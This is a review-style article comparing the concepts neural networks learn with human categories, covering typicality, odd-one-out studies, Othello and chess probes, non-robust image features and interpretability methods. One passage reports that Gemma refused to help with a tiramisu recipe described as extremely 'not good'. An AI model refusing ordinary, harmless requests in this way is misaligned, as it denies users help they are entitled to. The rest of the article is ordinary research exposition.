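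A low cosine correlation is not enough to show that typicality is missing from a model's representations. Cosine similarity depends on every coordinate, so typicality could lie along one direction and have little effect on the total. A linear probe trained on the human ratings might find it. Many models also split words into pieces, about two per item on average, which the researchers had to average, though they found no link between how a model split words and its results. There is also some doubt about what they measured, because the captions of the detailed results describe similarity to the centre of a cluster, not to the category name.

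### Asking the model instead

Researchers can also ask a model about typicality directly. Gupta, Haarer and colleagues did this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in five languages and eight categories, including fruits, sports and vehicles. They told the model to answer as a 35-year-old from the relevant country, explained what typicality is, and asked for a rating from 1 to 10. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers. For the human data, they used studies in which people listed as many members of a category as they could, and they counted an item as more typical if more people listed it.

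The average rank correlation was 0.74 in French, 0.69 in English, 0.46 in German, 0.44 in Spanish and 0.17 in Portuguese. The Portuguese data came from children, which may explain the low value. The amount of training text in each language doesn't explain the differences very well, since an estimated 2.9% of the text is French and 28% is English.

These correlations, at least in English and French, are much higher than those from embeddings. Gupta, Haarer and colleagues cite earlier studies with an average correlation of 0.29 for word2vec. In *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021), Misra, Ettinger and Rayz tested models on sentences about categories and found only moderate effects of typicality. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) used a similar method in Italian, comparing the probabilities that models assigned to two statements of the form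 "X is a type of Y". The models identified the more typical item more often when the two differed greatly in the human data. For Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy was almost 20% higher for big differences than for small ones.

Direct questions also work for less familiar categories. *Uncovering the semantics of concepts using GPT-4* reports that GPT-4's ratings of how well books fit a literary genre and how well tweets fit a political party matched human ratings at least as well as the best earlier method's did. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) asked models about the properties behind typicality. One prompt asked how likely a category member is to have a certain feature, and another asked how likely something with that feature is to belong to the category. Correlations with human answers varied widely by model, from 0.38 to 0.85 for the first question and from 0.34 to 0.77 for the second.

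A model can't produce accurate typicality ratings for hundreds of items unless it has the relevant information somewhere. The prompting results therefore count against the claim that language models lack this information, but not against the narrower claim that the cosine between two word representations doesn't reveal it. They also don't show that a model organises its own categories by typicality, since it might only reproduce what people say about the subject. Robins and penguins are the standard example in psychology textbooks, and the prompt for GPT-4o-mini included it.

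How closely a model's categories match human ones may also depend on the task used to measure them. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared the similarities between concepts implied by feature lists, odd-one-out choices and ratings of pairs. People's answers implied much the same structure in every task, but the structure implied by the answers of OpenAI's GPT-3 changed considerably from task to task. That is a problem for the kinds claim, which requires a grouping to persist when the method changes. However, GPT-3 dates from 2020 and is much weaker than current models, which may be more consistent.

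### Do models compress better than people?

The most striking claim in *From Tokens to Thoughts* is that language models compress concepts more efficiently than people do, at the cost of meaning. Shani and colleagues give each grouping a score, where lower is better:

L = I(X; C) + (β/n) Σ ‖eᵢ − mᵢ‖².

Here n is the number of items, eᵢ is the representation of item i, and mᵢ is the average representation of the items in its cluster. The second term is the distortion, which is low if the items in each cluster are close together. They set β, the weight of the distortion, to 1. The first term, the complexity, is the number of bits that the cluster provides about which item it is:

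I(X; C) = log₂ n − (1/n) Σ n_c log₂ n_c,

where n_c is the number of items in cluster c. It depends only on the sizes of the clusters, so exchanging a robin for a sofa would not change it. The clusters from the models had lower scores than the human categories for every number of clusters tested.

The comparison favours the models. K-means searches a model's representation space for the grouping with the lowest distortion, which is the second term of the score. If it succeeds, no other grouping with the same number of clusters can have less distortion in that space. Human categories have no coordinates of their own, so their distortion also has to be calculated from a model's representations. With the same number of clusters, human categories could score better only if their sizes made the complexity low enough to compensate.

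Suppose a model places four animals on a line, with the robin at 0, the penguin at 3, the salmon at 4 and the trout at 5. K-means with two clusters puts the robin on its own and the penguin with the fish, while people group the two birds together and the two fish together. Now suppose that in people's sense of similarity, the penguin is at 1 and the other animals are at the same positions as before.

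| Grouping | Complexity | Score in the model's space | Score in people's space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, penguin / salmon, trout | 1.00 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| Robin / penguin, salmon, trout | 0.81 | 1.31 | 2.98 |

Each grouping scores better in the space it came from. The original experiment tested only the equivalent of the model's space, so it shows that human categories differ from the tightest clusters in that space, but it doesn't show that people compress badly.

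The advantage at other numbers of clusters is less automatic but hard to interpret. Using fewer clusters lowers the complexity and using more lowers the distortion, so searching over many numbers of clusters gives two ways to get a good score. The score also depends on the scale of the model's space. Doubling all distances quadruples the distortion but leaves the complexity unchanged, so with β fixed at 1, scores from different models are comparable only if their representations share a scale.

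Shani and colleagues found no significant correlation between the score and results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, in 13 models. Llama 3.1 8B had the best score, 1.32, and answered 68% of the questions correctly, while Gemma 2 9B had the worst, 2.47, and answered 72% correctly. The researchers take this as a sign that people give up efficiency in return for flexibility. It could equally mean that the score doesn't measure anything a model needs.

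Whether human categories are efficient also depends on what they are supposed to preserve. The information bottleneck requires a code to keep information about a specific target, such as the right answer. Shani and colleagues had no such target and used distances between representations instead. Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues did have one in their work on colour names, and they found that human languages are close to the best possible balance between simplicity and accuracy. Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) applied the same approach to language models in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*. They concluded that human-like categories can emerge in these models through the same pressure for efficiency, which suggests that both people and models compress. However, several models settled on simpler systems than people use.

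### How the clusters form during training

Shani and colleagues also followed OLMo-7B, an open language model, through 57 copies saved between training steps 1,000 and 557,000. The AMI with human categories rose from almost zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 steps, which they put at 80% of its final level. After that, it improved slowly, while the layer with the best clusters moved from 29 to 23. The effective number of dimensions and the sparsity of the network's activity also changed quickly at first and then slowly. Results varied a lot from one copy to the next, so the exact timing is uncertain.

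They interpret this as evidence that models are biased toward compression over rich meaning from the beginning. But clusters that resemble human categories could form early without any loss of typicality. The early rise fits the theory of Saxe and colleagues, in which models learn broad distinctions first. Testing that theory would require measuring fine distinctions in the same copies to see whether they appear later.

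### What makes two objects similar

Category names give a model a good deal of information about what people expect. The odd-one-out task, which is to pick the least similar of three objects, avoids this because people and models can use any kind of similarity. Zheng, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, began collecting people's choices for 1,854 everyday objects. The third object affects how people compare the other two. Tomato and milk go together if the third object is a table, but if it is wine, people may pair the milk and wine because both are drinks.

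To explain the choices, the researchers give each object a short list of numbers, none of them negative and most close to zero. If xᵢ, xⱼ and xₖ are the lists for three objects, the probability that someone pairs i with j is

exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)].

Suppose items vary on two dimensions, food and drink, with tomato at (1.5, 0), milk at (1.2, 1.5), wine at (0.6, 1.5) and table at (0, 0). When the third item is table, tomato and milk form a pair 75% of the time. If wine replaces table, tomato and milk form a pair only 22% of the time, and milk and wine form a pair 70% of the time.

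*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used this method to compare people with two models. It drew on 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people and the same number from each model. GPT-3.5, which could only read text, received a short description of each object, while Gemini Pro Vision received photographs. The choices covered only 0.44% of the possible triplets, but that was enough to fit the dimensions and predict new choices. Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each model because this matched the number already known for people and further dimensions added little.

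| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| New choices predicted (chance is 33.3%) | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Highest possible, given inconsistent choices | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Dimensions that were easy to name, out of 66 | 60 | 57 | 62 |
| Dimensions that correlate with a human one above 0.4 | 31 | 42 | – |
| Dimensions needed per object | 3–8 | 2–10 | 7–13 |

Many of the dimensions had obvious names, such as "animal-related" and "food-related". Ten of the researchers suggested names after looking at the objects with the highest values on each dimension. Dimensions fitted to random representations had no recognisable meaning, so the method doesn't produce meaningful dimensions regardless of its input.

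The differences are at least as informative as the similarities. People had dimensions for red, white and black, and for shapes such as tubes. GPT-3.5 had none for colour or shape, perhaps because the descriptions it was given rarely mention what an object looks like. Gemini, which was given the photographs, had some dimensions for shape and texture but still none for red or black. Both models also had separate dimensions for things that people tend to combine, such as vegetables and other food, or livestock and wild animals.

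The 66 dimensions came from the researchers' own dimensionality reduction of the models' answers, so they don't show that the models use 66 dimensions internally. For two open models, the researchers also measured how well the answers and the internal features each matched human similarities. For Llama 3.1, the correlation was 0.51 for answers and 0.49 for features. For Qwen2-VL, it was 0.70 for answers and 0.42 for features. However, Qwen2-VL's features came from the part that processes images, while its answers also depend on a language model. As with typicality, a model's answers can be more human-like than the representations researchers happen to examine.

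*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) examined the internal representations of Llama 3 70B instead. These predicted human odd-one-out choices, though less accurately than the 67.7% ceiling set by agreement between people. Much like GPT-3.5's answers, the representations were weaker on visual properties.

### The opposite bias in vision networks

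In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues studied VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. VGG-16 can't answer questions, so they simulated 20 million odd-one-out choices by finding the two images in each triplet with the most similar representations and treating the third as the odd one out. They then used *VICE* (2022), a method that derives dimensions from such choices and estimates how certain each value is, and obtained 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

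Most of the human dimensions were about meaning, while the network's were mainly visual. Four other vision networks had the same visual bias. The network's similarities between objects correlated at 0.55 with people's. Even where one of the network's dimensions seemed to have a human counterpart, the match was only approximate. Naming dimensions by their strongest examples can hide such differences, because two dimensions can both have animals at the top and still order the remaining objects differently.

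So GPT-3.5 and Gemini relied more on meaning than people do, and vision networks relied more on appearance. The most natural explanation is the training data and the task, although the models also differ in design. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) had already compared these factors in vision networks and found that the training data and objective greatly affected how well a network matched human similarity judgements, while its size and design made almost no difference. The networks represented food and animals well, but not sports equipment or things associated with royalty, which belong together because of what people do with them.

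*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) treats the results of Du and colleagues as part of a wider convergence between models, human judgements and brain activity. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 imaging studies in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* and found that larger models often predict brain activity better. In one of those studies, however, this advantage shrank or reversed after controlling for the number of dimensions.

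### Training models to match people

If a network represents the right properties but weights them wrongly, a simple correction should help. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested this by fitting a linear transformation to human similarity judgements. Such a transformation can stretch some directions and shrink others, but it can't add information that the network has lost. It substantially improved agreement with people on two other sets of judgements not used in the fitting. Much of the mismatch therefore came from how properties were weighted, as in the earlier example where two models gave "grows" and "moves" different weights.

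People distinguish both between breeds of dog and between living and non-living things. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler et al., 2025) reports that vision models don't capture all of these levels well. *When AI “thinks” like us*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, explains that the models have particular difficulty with things that are related in meaning but look different.

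The team's method, AligNet, trains a teacher model to imitate human similarity judgements, then adjusts other vision models to give their representations a similar structure. The adjusted models matched people better at several levels and did better on other tasks, including ones with images unlike those in their training data. This is good evidence that human-like similarities can be useful to a model. The improved match also means that the original training had not produced these similarities on its own, so we can learn little from the adjusted models about which categories networks form without human guidance.

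### How far the match goes

Learned categories match human ones best when the categories are broad. Animals, food and vehicles form separate groups in both clusters and odd-one-out choices, and across models with quite different training, although the studies mostly used words and objects that people find easy to classify. Within categories, language models can often reproduce human typicality judgements when asked, but nobody has shown that their representations are organised around typicality. The dimensions behind similarity judgements match least reliably. Just over half of GPT-3.5's dimensions and just over a third of Gemini's had no close human counterpart, and different models weighted colour, shape and meaning differently. A network could therefore classify a robin, a penguin and a salmon as people do while using different features, and misclassify another animal when the two sets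 of features indicate different categories.

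## Do models use concepts that people have no words for?

Models can group things in unfamiliar ways that are still easy to describe with existing words. For example, GPT-3.5 and Gemini separated vegetables from other food more than people do. It is harder to show that a model relies on a concept people have never named, partly because researchers usually start by looking for categories they already know.

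### Black and white, or mine and yours

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of moves from 20 million random games. The network was never given the rules or a picture of the board, yet its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation alone can't explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when the training data excluded every game that began with one particular opening move, out of the four possible.

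Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, compared with about 27% when applied to an untrained network. Nonlinear probes were wrong 1.7% of the time. They concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the linear probes but relabelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the current player and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The probes' best accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%.

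A little algebra explains the difference. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. The disc's colour is then the product mt:

| Turn (t) | Owner (m) | Product (mt) | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (1) | Current player (1) | 1 | Black |
| Black (1) | Opponent (−1) | −1 | White |
| White (−1) | Current player (1) | −1 | White |
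| White (−1) | Opponent (−1) | 1 | Black |

If the network stores m and t along separate directions, a linear probe can only calculate am + bt + c. Its results for the two black cases add up to 2c, as do its results for the two white cases, so it can't be positive for both black cases and negative for both white ones. A nonlinear probe can recover colour by multiplying m and t. The linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect colour, while the network stored the board linearly in terms of ownership. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that ownership also suits the task better, since the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs are the player's own.

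Both teams also tested whether the network uses its representation of the board by changing its activations. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. Nanda and colleagues just added the direction for "mine" or "yours". Both teams then checked whether the network predicted the moves that are legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 test positions, the average number of wrong or missing moves was 2.72 without an intervention, 0.12 with the first method and 0.10 with the second.

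This is strong evidence for the use claim. We can't tell from the numbers alone whether the model represents a disc as "mine" or as "black", because flipping a disc changes both its owner and its colour. The better argument for ownership is that one fixed direction per square works on every turn, whereas a direction for "black" would have to reverse each turn.

The network's representation of the board doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about halfway through a game, they could often read the legal moves from an earlier layer than the one where they could read the complete board, perhaps because simpler rules work when few squares are empty. But later work supports the main finding. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested seven kinds of language model, including Mistral and Qwen2.5, and found evidence that they learn the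 board too.

"Mine" and "yours" are everyday words, so describing this network's concepts takes no new vocabulary. When a probe for one human concept fails, the model may be using another.

### Adding numbers by rotating

Another group, led by Neel Nanda, trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. In 2023, they found that it had learned a less familiar method, which was to treat the numbers as angles.

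The calculation is easier to follow with 10 in place of 113. The numbers from 0 to 9 are then points on a circle, 36° apart. To add 7 and 8, the network starts from their coordinates. The number 7 is at 252°, or (−0.31, −0.95), and 8 is at 288°, or (0.31, −0.95). Two rules from trigonometry combine them:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

The result is (−1, 0), halfway round the circle. That is the position of 5, the remainder when 15 is divided by 10.

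The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of its angle to this point. The right answer, 5, scores 1, but 4 and 6 score 0.81, and with 113 numbers the neighbours would score 0.998. A second circle, on which each number is 108° from the next, separates them better because 4 and 6 score −0.31 there. If we add the scores from both circles, 5 gets 2 and no other number gets more than 0.5. The real network used five such circles. Removing any one of them made its predictions worse, but removing other frequencies did not.

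People don't add numbers by representing them as points and adding the points' angles, but they have words for every step. Networks don't have to add this way either. Zhong and colleagues showed in 2023 that some similar networks average the two points instead.

In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark reported that three language models with six to eight billion parameters also use circles to add ordinary numbers. One circle repeats every ten numbers, so it represents the last digit. Llama converts months into numbers before adding them, so this result is compatible with the finding that it doesn't add months by moving round the circle of months.

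### Patterns that people overlook

A tiny change to a photograph of a dog can make an image classifier label it "frog", even though people see no difference. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues proposed that such changes alter patterns that really help predict the label but are too faint for people to notice.

They defined this precisely for two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. A feature f(x) is a number calculated from the pixels of a photograph x. It is useful if y f(x) is positive on average, and non-robust if very slight changes to the photographs can make that average negative.

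To test whether useful, non-robust features exist, the researchers used a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training photograph until a classifier gave it a particular wrong label, then recorded that label as the correct one. In the strictest version, every photograph in a class got the same wrong label, so all the dogs might be labelled "frog". They trained a new network on these photographs and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones.

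The new network classified 43.7% of the ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. If it had learned from the visible animals, it would have called real dogs "frogs" and got almost everything wrong, so it could only have learned what real frogs have in common from the faint changes. Not all such changes carry this kind of information. In a reply, Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that fooled a classifier but taught a new network nothing useful.

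Researchers disagree about what these patterns are. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in 2020 that they could be either real properties that people overlook or artefacts of the way deep networks process images. Even an artefact can be informative. Lens flare, for example, is produced inside the camera, but we can use it to work out roughly where the sun is.

The patterns are real at least in the sense that they help classify new photographs. Ilyas and colleagues also found signs that networks of different designs learn similar patterns, so the patterns are less likely to be a quirk of one network. But all these networks learned from the same photographs, so the patterns could come from the cameras or the image processing rather than the animals. Testing whether the patterns still predict the label when both the cameras and the processing change would help.

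People may also perceive them to some extent. In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two subtly altered photographs and asked which looked more like, for instance, a cat. People picked the one altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess programs play better than any person, so they may well have concepts that experts lack. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search through possible sequences of moves. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in the network, although it had never seen a human game.

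Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) reported a partial mismatch between human concepts and those of a transformer that plays chess at grandmaster level, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. They describe the deeper representations as alien. Given the Othello results, though, the deeper layers may contain familiar information in another form.

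Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for new concepts directly. They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with weaker ones it had considered. A concept is a direction v in activation space that satisfies

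v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t, where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations in the chosen and the weaker continuation. In other words, the chosen plan contains more of the concept. Among the directions that meet this condition, the method picks the one with the smallest Σ|vᵢ|, which leaves most entries at zero.

They then tested whether each candidate concept could be taught. They took an early version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right moves in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, using random positions from AlphaZero's games as a comparison. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

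To check that a concept was new, they applied SVD separately to the network's activations for AlphaZero's games and for human games. They kept the concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than the patterns from human games. This step removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. The test measures what happens in human games rather than what people know, so an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely get to use could pass as new.

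Finally, they worked with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told the players what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
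| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moves it two squares further along the same diagonal, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The advanced pawn weakens the black king's defences just enough for White to make a later queen sacrifice that would otherwise lose. Another puzzle for the same concept involves a slow queen move and an unusual pawn sacrifice. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, but they admit that it isn't clear exactly what the examples have in common. The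 grandmaster's score on this concept still rose from zero to two out of four.

This is promising evidence that people can learn a concept without having a word for it, but four players is a small sample, and the new puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have learned a more general lesson, to look for counterintuitive moves, though the researchers think this is less likely with players who already do so routinely. A control group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would help test these explanations, as the comparison did for the early version of the program.

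### Giving machine concepts names

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes inventing words for concepts that people and machines don't share, partly because familiar labels can mislead. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a unit that tracked whether a review was positive or negative and called it a "sentiment neuron". A new word would remind people that the unit may differ from human ideas of sentiment in ways nobody has checked.

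One method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents it, so the model's behaviour changes only when someone uses the word. Each training example contains a request that uses the word, a preferred response and a rejected one.

In two of their three demonstrations, they use a new word to teach Google's Gemma model a human concept. One word made Gemma much better at writing answers of a requested length. The other made its answers more varied. When Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right one. The second word raised this chance considerably.

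The third demonstration goes in the other direction. Gemma scored its own responses, and the researchers trained a word for the ones it scored highly. Gemma answered enthusiastically when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this sense, but refused to help when asked for one that was extremely "not good". The average scores were 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, a fairly small difference.

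One objection is that ordinary language is enough if we allow longer descriptions. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be true, but reply that long descriptions are awkward to use and combine. For example, it would be hard to talk about houseboats without the word "house". This is a good argument for new words, but it only shows that they are convenient, while the paper's title implies that they are necessary.

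*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on seven simple concepts, such as flattery and wrong answers. On average, a new word moved Gemma 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to that of the training examples. The researchers also asked Gemma what each word meant, and another model turned the answers into an instruction. Using that instruction instead of the word moved Gemma 83% of the way.

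Some descriptions were odd. Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average response shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The request also shortened the answers of Gemini, another Google model. Here "lack" is an unfamiliar word for the familiar concept of brevity. A better example of a machine concept is a response to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time with a new word and 28% with examples in the prompt.

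An independent test by Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, was less encouraging. They trained two new words for Mistral 7B, one for short answers and one for answers suitable for children. For short answers, the new word and plain English instructions each closed 95% of the gap. For children's answers, the instructions closed 86% and the new word 69%, which fell to 23% when both new words were used together. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues had more success with combinations, including words they trained together. *Concept Tokens* (2026) reports that a single learned word may not reliably store detailed facts.

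These studies show that new words can control a model. They provide less evidence about whether people can learn machine concepts this way, because the trained word is a list of numbers that only the model can use. To understand the word, people still have to rely on examples or the model's own description.

### Could some concepts be beyond people?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the term "alien concepts" for concepts that matter to a model's computation but that people fundamentally cannot understand. They conjecture that networks that generalise have few or none. In the strong version of this conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, people can understand everything important to such a system's behaviour, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as external memory. In the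 weak version, people can understand most of it.

They compare the idea to universal computers, each of which can simulate any other. Perhaps minds above some threshold can likewise understand each other's explanations. They haven't defined the threshold or argued that the conjecture is true, but they do argue that interpretability research depends on the weak version.

One reason for optimism is that a network can generalise only by exploiting regularities, and regularities make a shorter description possible. The conjecture doesn't cover a network that has memorised a million unrelated cases, which would have no such description. But even a shorter description may be too long for a person to understand. One with a hundred million steps could be far shorter than the data it explains, and a person could check any step without ever understanding the whole. The conjecture probably depends mainly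 on whether being able to check any step counts as understanding.

The evidence so far differs greatly between concepts that have no name, concepts that people can learn, and concepts that nobody could grasp. Models clearly use some patterns that had no name before researchers found them. Non-robust image features are the best example, because changing them changes the network's answer.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests testing whether a person has understood a machine's concept by asking them to predict how it applies to new examples. The grandmasters' results are preliminary evidence that people can pass this kind of test.

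Nobody has shown that a model uses a concept people could never grasp. This would be difficult to show, because someone who fails to learn a concept might succeed with better teaching or more than four puzzles. The AlphaZero study doesn't measure how common such concepts are, because the researchers kept only teachable ones. The candidates they rejected may have been useless or already present in the early version of the program. Researchers can measure and manipulate non-robust features with a computer, but nobody has shown whether people can learn to recognise them by eye.

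## How should a learned ontology change the way we interpret a model?

The network trained on Othello represented each disc as "mine" or "yours", so linear probes that looked for black and white did poorly. Researchers interpreting a model can start with a human concept and look for it in the activations, or start with the model's own units and try to describe them. If the model had exactly the same ontology as people, both approaches would match the same concepts to the same units. When the ontologies differ, each approach leads to a different kind of mistake.

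### Starting from human concepts

To train a linear probe for questions, for example, researchers collect sentences that are questions and sentences that aren't. They record a layer's activations x for each sentence, then fit weights w and a constant b so that w · x + b is positive for questions and negative for the rest. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this kind of work flourished between 2016 and 2019 and catalogued many kinds of information that activations contain. We still have to work out what we can conclude from the presence of that information.

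The main problem is that the model may not use what the probe finds. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues deleted grammatical information, such as parts of speech, from BERT's activations and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. A probe's accuracy on a property poorly predicted how much deleting that property harmed BERT's performance. A probe's accuracy can also partly reflect what the probe learned during its own training. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang gave words random labels and found that flexible probes could learn these labels too, by memorising which word had which label.

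A concept bottleneck model forces the network to use the chosen concepts. In the design Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, experts list the concepts in advance. One part of the model predicts them from the input, and another computes the answer from these predictions alone. For instance, a model that grades arthritis in knee X-rays first estimates signs such as bone spurs. If it misses a bone spur, a doctor can correct the estimate, and the model recalculates the grade.

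However, a bottleneck can leak information that isn't on the list. Suppose the only listed concept is "animal", and the task is to say which of the canary, the salmon, the oak and the rose are kept at home. With a strict yes or no, the canary and the salmon get the same value, as do the oak and the rose, so the model can't get more than half the answers right. If the bottleneck passes on a score between 0 and 1, training can give the canary 0.9, the salmon 1, the rose 0.1 and the oak 0. All four scores look like sensible answers to whether something is an animal, but the rest of the model can use the 0.9 and the 0.1 to identify the canary and the rose as the ones kept at home.

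Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated such a leak in 2021 with handwritten digits. Their bottleneck had two concepts, whether the digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, and the task was to tell odd digits from even ones. They removed every 4 and 5 from the images, so the correct answer for both concepts was always "no". The model still did better than chance, because some digits look a little more like a 4 or a 5 than others.

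### Starting from the model's units

The other route usually begins with a sparse autoencoder and automatic descriptions of its latents, so nobody has to list the concepts beforehand. But a description based on a latent's strongest examples may not fit the much larger number of weaker ones. The description also depends on the text the examples come from. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the same unit in BERT seemed to represent different things depending on which dataset they searched for examples.

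Descriptions of latents can also be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) measured how well single latents from Google's Gemma 2 9B could detect known properties. The measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it, so guessing gives 0.5. One latent detected examples connected to Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

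### Two directions that need not agree

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes concept learning from interpretation exactly, by treating every concept as a set of inputs. The human concept "tiger" is the set of all inputs that show a tiger, and a unit defines the set of inputs that activate it. Concept learning starts from a human set and looks for units that match it, while interpretation starts from a unit's set and looks for human concepts that match it.

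Two functions describe these directions. For a set of inputs A, f(A) is the set of all units that are active on every input in A. For a set of units M, g(M) is the set of inputs on which every unit in M is active. In Zhang and colleagues' example, three units are active on all tigers, but one of them, N₄, is also active on all cars. Adding zebras and house cats to the example makes it easier to see how units combine:

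| Unit | Tigers | Cars | Zebras | House cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₁ | Active | – | Active | – |
| N₂ | Active | – | – | Active |
| N₃ | – | Active | – | – |
| N₄ | Active | Active | – | – |

Someone who starts from tigers finds that the units active on all of them are f(tigers) = {N₁, N₂, N₄}, and may conclude that N₄ is a tiger unit. That result is correct, but g(N₄), which gives everything N₄ is active on, includes cars as well as tigers. N₁ and N₂ together pick out exactly the tigers, although neither does so alone. The only unit active on all house cats is N₂, which is also active on tigers, so these units can't pick out house cats without including tigers.

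A is contained in g(M) exactly when M is contained in f(A). Adding inputs to A can only shrink f(A), the set of units that cover all of A, and adding units to M can only shrink g(M), the set of inputs those units share. We can therefore test whether a concept matches a set of units by applying f to the concept's inputs and then applying g to the result. If g(f(A)) = A, as with tigers, the units can distinguish the concept from everything else in the data. For house cats, g(f(A)) also includes other inputs.

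Whether a unit is polysemantic also depends on the vocabulary used to describe it. N₄ has two meanings in a vocabulary with separate words for tigers and cars, but it would have one if tigers and cars shared a visible pattern that people had a word for. Cammarata, for example, explains the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three increasingly strict ways a set of units can match a concept. The set detects the concept if all its units are active on every example, whatever else activates them. It separates the concept if no other input in the data also activates all of them. It approximates the concept if this also holds, within a small error, for points in activation space outside the data. A unit can therefore separate tigers in one collection of photographs and still respond to something unfamiliar in a new one.

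### Combining units in Gemma

In a basic SAE, each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. If other groups surround a concept, no single boundary can isolate it, but several together can. Zhang and colleagues tested this on artificial clusters using the F1 score, which is high only if the latents respond to most examples of the concept and little else, and is 1 for a perfect match. For one surrounded cluster, the score rose from 0.405 with one latent to 0.887 with seven, counting only points that activated all seven.

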